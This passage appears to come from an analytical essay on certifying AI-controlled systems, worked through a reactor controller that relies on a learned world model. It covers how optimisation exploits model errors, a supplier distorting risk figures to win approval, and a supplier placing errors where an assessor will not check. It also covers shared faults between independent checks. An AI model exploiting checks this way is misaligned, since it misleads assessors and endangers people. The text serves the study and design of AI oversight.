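A second estimate with independent errors is a more reliable check, provided the search never has access to it. If the controller picks one of the 23 plans and the assessor tests only that plan against the second estimate, it has a 2.3% chance of passing again. If the designer may submit the next plan each time one fails, the chance that one of the 23 passes is 41%. The assessor should therefore ask how many candidates the firm has tried, including controllers that it dropped after trials. A controller that overpressures 15 batches in 100,000 has a 5% chance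 of completing 20,000 batches without an overpressure. If the firm tried ten such controllers, there is a 40% chance that it has at least one clean record to submit.

### Evidence from learned world models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding good results, call this model exploitation. They often train a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its actions, inside a learned model because real trials are expensive. *RENEW* (2026) describes exploitation as the central weakness of this approach. The policy finds transitions that the model predicts incorrectly and earns high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the problem to regions with little data, where the policy has no real trials to correct the model's errors. It also reports that robot controllers optimised in simulation routinely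 exploit differences between the simulator and real physics.

Policies don't always exploit their world models. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a policy learned to swing up a two-link pendulum, and its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this was probably because the policy looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, so it could correct for errors as they appeared.

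The reactor's controller could do both, which should help with ordinary pressure drifts. It helps less when one wrong move starts a runaway reaction that the coolant can't stop. Thirty episodes are also too few to show whether a policy has found an error that matters once in 100,000 batches.

LawZero's guarantees don't yet cover this kind of pressure. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside the scope of their safety argument, but a controller that searches for low risk figures produces such queries even without hostile intent. The safety margin they recommend may also be too small for a small share of queries. If that share is 0.1%, a controller that searches through 1,000 unrelated plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one whose margin is too small. If the error makes that plan look safe, the controller will tend to choose it.

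### Allowing for a model that is wrong

A fresh check on the chosen plan doesn't help if the whole model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is always conditional on the argument behind it. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In one published example, a report puts that probability at one in a billion. A reader who thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, should put the total risk at just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

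For the firm's older vessel, the normal curve gives a 2.9 in 10 million chance of exceeding the pressure limit, while the heavier-tailed t distribution gives 6.6 in 10,000. If d is the assessor's probability that the normal class is wrong, and the t distribution describes what happens in that case, her overall risk is

(1 − d) × 2.9 in 10 million + d × 6.6 in 10,000.

This exceeds the limit of 1 in 100,000 once d is above about 1.5%, even though the stated risk was thirty-five times lower than the limit. Few engineers would claim to be 98.5% sure that a curve fitted to 1,000 peaks is still right five standard deviations from the mean.

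If this t distribution were the only alternative, the assessor could settle the matter from the records, because 1,000 typical batches provide about 47 nats of evidence for it over the normal curve. The remaining doubt would concern curves that nobody has tried. If the curve can be any symmetric, single-peaked one with the same mean and variance, the risk could be as high as 9 in 1,000, and a doubt of 0.11% could then be enough for the certificate to fail. If the assessor trusts only the mean and variance, a doubt of 0.025% is enough.

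To gauge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest separately estimating the probability that the theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculation is correct. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, and Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip in a simple calculation is not unreasonable. Calculation errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. For nine years, a search routine in Java's standard libraries contained a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

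The three-way split shows how little a formal proof can contribute on its own. Suppose the assessor is 99.99% sure of the chemistry, 98% sure that the model includes every important route to overpressure, and 99.9% sure of the calculation. Her total doubt is 2.1%. A machine-checked proof could remove nearly all doubt about the calculation, but the total would fall only to 2.0%.

When the stated risk is tiny, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a wrong model could just as well have overstated the risk.

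The assessor can also reduce the harm a wrong model would cause. Suppose the older vessel had a relief valve that failed to open only once in 400 demands, whatever the cause of the pressure. Its risk would be about 1.7 in a million even if the normal class were certainly wrong, so her doubt about the class would no longer affect the decision. Reducing the harm is often cheaper than becoming 99.9% sure of a model.

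### What a second model or team adds

Ord and colleagues also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to fail. Suppose the supplier has a 5% chance of missing an important route to overpressure. If a second team has the same chance and its misses are independent of the supplier's, the chance that both miss a route is 0.25%, well below the older vessel's 1.5% threshold. But if the second team misses 40% of the routes that the supplier misses, the chance is 2%, which is too high for the certificate. The second check is enough only if the second team misses less than about 30% of what the supplier misses.

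*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a carefully tested reference program.

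Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so common teaching does not explain the shared failures.

The shared faults tended to be subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. More than one student checked whether three points were in line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also puts them in line. The program by the student with the most experience of real-time systems shared several faults with other programs. About half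 of the faults appeared in two or more programs, possibly because testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the natural ones.

The experiment supports using a second check, but also distrusting the usual calculation of its value. By the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair failed on about 13. Adding a second program therefore reduced the number of cases where every program failed by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900.

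Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of these critics of misstating what they did. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the method is attracting interest again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. If one language model writes all the versions, one would expect their errors to overlap more than those of the 27 students, though Knight and Leveson's data can't show how much more.

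Two suppliers of world models have even more ways to make the same mistake, because they may reason alike and may also learn from the same plant log. LawZero's safety theorem also covers only a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether its protection extends to several interacting Predictors.

Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers study how parts could fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. The assessor can likewise give the second team different evidence and a different method, such as valve counters and a hand-written heat balance instead of the operators' log and a neural network.

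She can also measure how much the teams' misses overlap. Suppose she gives both teams the drawings of 100 plants that have had accidents, without the accident reports, and asks for the likely causes. The first team misses the real cause in 10 cases, the second in 8, and both miss it in 5. If the misses were independent, she would expect about one joint miss. The second team missed half of what the first missed, so it does not meet the 30% standard for the older vessel. She should treat even a good result with caution, because ten misses is a small sample and accidents with known causes are probably easier to diagnose than the hazard she is worried about.

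### Whether honest error is the lesser problem

Defenders of the Scientist AI design can reasonably say that an honest supplier makes the assessor's task easier, because more computing power and better data can reduce many of its errors. Honest errors also don't depend on which questions the assessor will check. Suppose a supplier is wrong on 10 questions out of 1,000, and the assessor checks 50 at random. She has about a 40% chance of finding an error. If she instead chose the 50 predictably, a distorting supplier could answer those correctly and put all ten errors elsewhere.

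Bengio and colleagues make a related point about unclear meanings. They argue that if the Predictor sometimes misreads what a statement refers to, the mistakes are dangerous only if they combine to allow harm, which an isolated misreading usually won't do.

Errors in the lasting gap, by contrast, remain however much computing power and data of the same kind the supplier gets, and the supplier cannot see them. A supplier that hides a blocked coolant line has represented the blockage somewhere, so changing its incentives or inspecting the network might reveal it. If the supplier has never considered blocked lines, there is no such representation for either test to detect. Bengio and colleagues propose, as future engineering, an estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk figures, so that the guardrail can be stricter where the error is large. This could help with the computation gap, but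 if the estimator learns from the same records as the Predictor, it will probably miss what they leave out.

An honest supplier doesn't place its errors at weak points, but a controller that searches all 1,000 questions for low risk figures will find the ten wrong answers whether or not anyone placed them there. In the feeding example, all 23 plans that passed were too dangerous, even though half the supplier's estimates were too high. When a single certificate relies on a strong search, honest errors can do nearly as much damage as deliberate distortion. Distortion would probably be the worse problem in a supplier that advises on many matters, because errors on different questions could serve a single end.

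### Whether any world model can support a guarantee

Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that any model of the physical world could be accurate enough for a guarantee. The formula from Ord and colleagues makes this doubt precise, since a certificate can't be more trustworthy than the model it depends on. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference in Oxford put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole below 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure the physics behind such a figure is right. A claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 is far larger, but it is still smaller than any plausible chance that a learned model of a chemical plant leaves something out.

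Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a dangerous AI would itself show that accurate models are possible, but a certificate needs a model that is accurate across more cases than such an AI does. To carry out a plan, the AI needs a model that is accurate along one course of events, and it can adjust its actions on the way. A guarantee has to cover every course of events that the certified system could bring about.

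Proponents have a better reply. They can argue that the model doesn't have to predict the vessel accurately, since they define it as one that errs towards including too much. Ord and colleagues similarly require theories and models to be adequate for their purpose rather than correct, as Newtonian mechanics is for many purposes. For the reactor, it may be enough to show that the pressure can't rise out of control while the coolant flow is above 40 litres a minute and the feed is below a set rate. Engineers can check that claim against heat-balance calculations and tests on a small vessel. The claim doesn't cover how often the flow drops, so the firm measures the flow continuously and closes the feed if it falls too low. The guarantee then depends on a flow sensor and a shut-off valve, which people can test thousands of times.

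The list of conditions may be incomplete. For example, someone might load the wrong resin, which a flow sensor would not detect. The assessor can therefore never remove all doubt, but the remaining doubt is about whether a short list is complete, and a chemist can read that list and add to it.

The proponents seem to have the better case for a closed vessel with a safe way to stop, but the critics have the better case for AI systems that advise or negotiate with people. Nobody knows how to write a short list of conditions under which such a system can't do serious harm, or how to build a sensor that detects when one of those conditions fails. Stopping may not be safe either, as with the patients in the intensive-care unit. A world model may still help people find hazards in these systems, but a numerical guarantee based on it would not deserve much trust at present.

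### Failures and requirements

The table lists the failures an assessor must allow for. The no-motive argument deals with the first if she accepts its assumptions about rarity and training.

| Failure | Does the no-motive argument remove it? | How it shows | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier distorts figures to influence approval | Largely, if its assumptions hold | Figures change when a coin toss changes who gains | Training code, all discarded versions, tests with swapped incentives |
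| The supplier reports what inspectors would record | No | It misses a staged fault that the gauge hides | Staged faults with misleading gauges |
| The network approximates its posterior poorly | No | Incoherent answers; figures that shift with more computing power | Coherence tests and a margin below the limit |
| The true explanation is missing | No | Near-zero answers for known hazards; peaks that the model rates as almost impossible | A hazard study, a wider class, worst-case figures |
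| The records omit or slant failures | No, even if people did it on purpose | Gaps in batch numbers; disagreement with a second record | A random inspection and a measured reporting rate |
| Conditions change | No | Few past batches resemble the new ones | A stated operating range and an expiry date |
| The supplier is overconfident about rare cases | No | Good average calibration but too many failures in critical cases | Separate tests of critical cases |
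| A search selects the model's errors | No | Chosen plans do worse than their estimates | The number of candidates tried and a check kept out of the search |
| A second check shares the first one's errors | No | Both miss the same causes of past accidents | Different evidence and methods, with measured overlap |
| The argument has a flaw that nobody has named | No | Often only through an accident | An explicit allowance for doubt and a safeguard that doesn't use the model |

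### A certificate for the reactor

On the evidence so far, the assessor can't certify the original reactor at 1 overpressure in 100,000 batches. The supplier's posterior figure is 0.66 in 100,000, but that assumes the cooling jacket is either clear or fouled and nothing else goes wrong. The 20,000 trial batches support an upper bound of 15 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, which is about the strongest claim the firm can make if it wants a certificate now.

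One important strength of the trial is that the controller itself ran those batches, so the record already reflects any errors the controller had found in the world model. The trial loses this strength if the firm retrains the controller or lets it search a wider range of settings.

The firm could reach the limit by fitting an automatic relief valve like those on its other line. The valve must work in the conditions that would make it open, so the firm tests it 200 times with overheated resin. If it opens every time, its failure rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound of 2.2 overpressures per million batches, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Blocked coolant lines now matter much less, even though the supplier never thought of them, because the valve responds to the pressure whatever its cause.

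That leaves 7.8 in a million for the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the assessor's doubt is 1%, the risk in the flawed case may be as high as 7.8 in 10,000. This would cover a plant in which the pressure runs away ten times as often as the trial's bound allows and the valve fails half the time. She could then sign a statement such as this:

> We put the risk of overpressure at no more than 1 in 100,000 per batch, with at least 90% confidence in the test bounds and allowing a 1% chance that this argument is flawed. This figure applies to the current version of the controller and the resin used in the trials, with feed rates and coolant temperatures inside the trial range. We base it on 20,000 trial batches and 200 valve tests. We used the supplier's world model to look for hazards and to check that an open valve releases pressure faster than the reaction can raise it. We did not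 rely on the model's estimate of how often the pressure runs away. The certificate lapses after one year, or earlier if the firm changes the controller, the resin or the operating range.

Before signing, she should inspect the raw pressure traces from the trial, because the standby operator may have stopped a runaway that the log records as a normal batch. One such intervention would raise the trial's bound from 15 to 24 in 100,000. The combined figure would still be about 3.5 in a million, but several interventions would be reason to doubt the controller itself.

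Frequent valve openings also give early warning that the trial's bound is wrong. If the bound is right, the valve should open on average at most 1.5 times in a year of 10,000 batches, and the chance of five or more openings in that year is less than 2%. A sealed counter on the valve would record the openings without relying on the operators. The assessor should suspend the certificate at the fifth opening in a year, without waiting for an overpressure.
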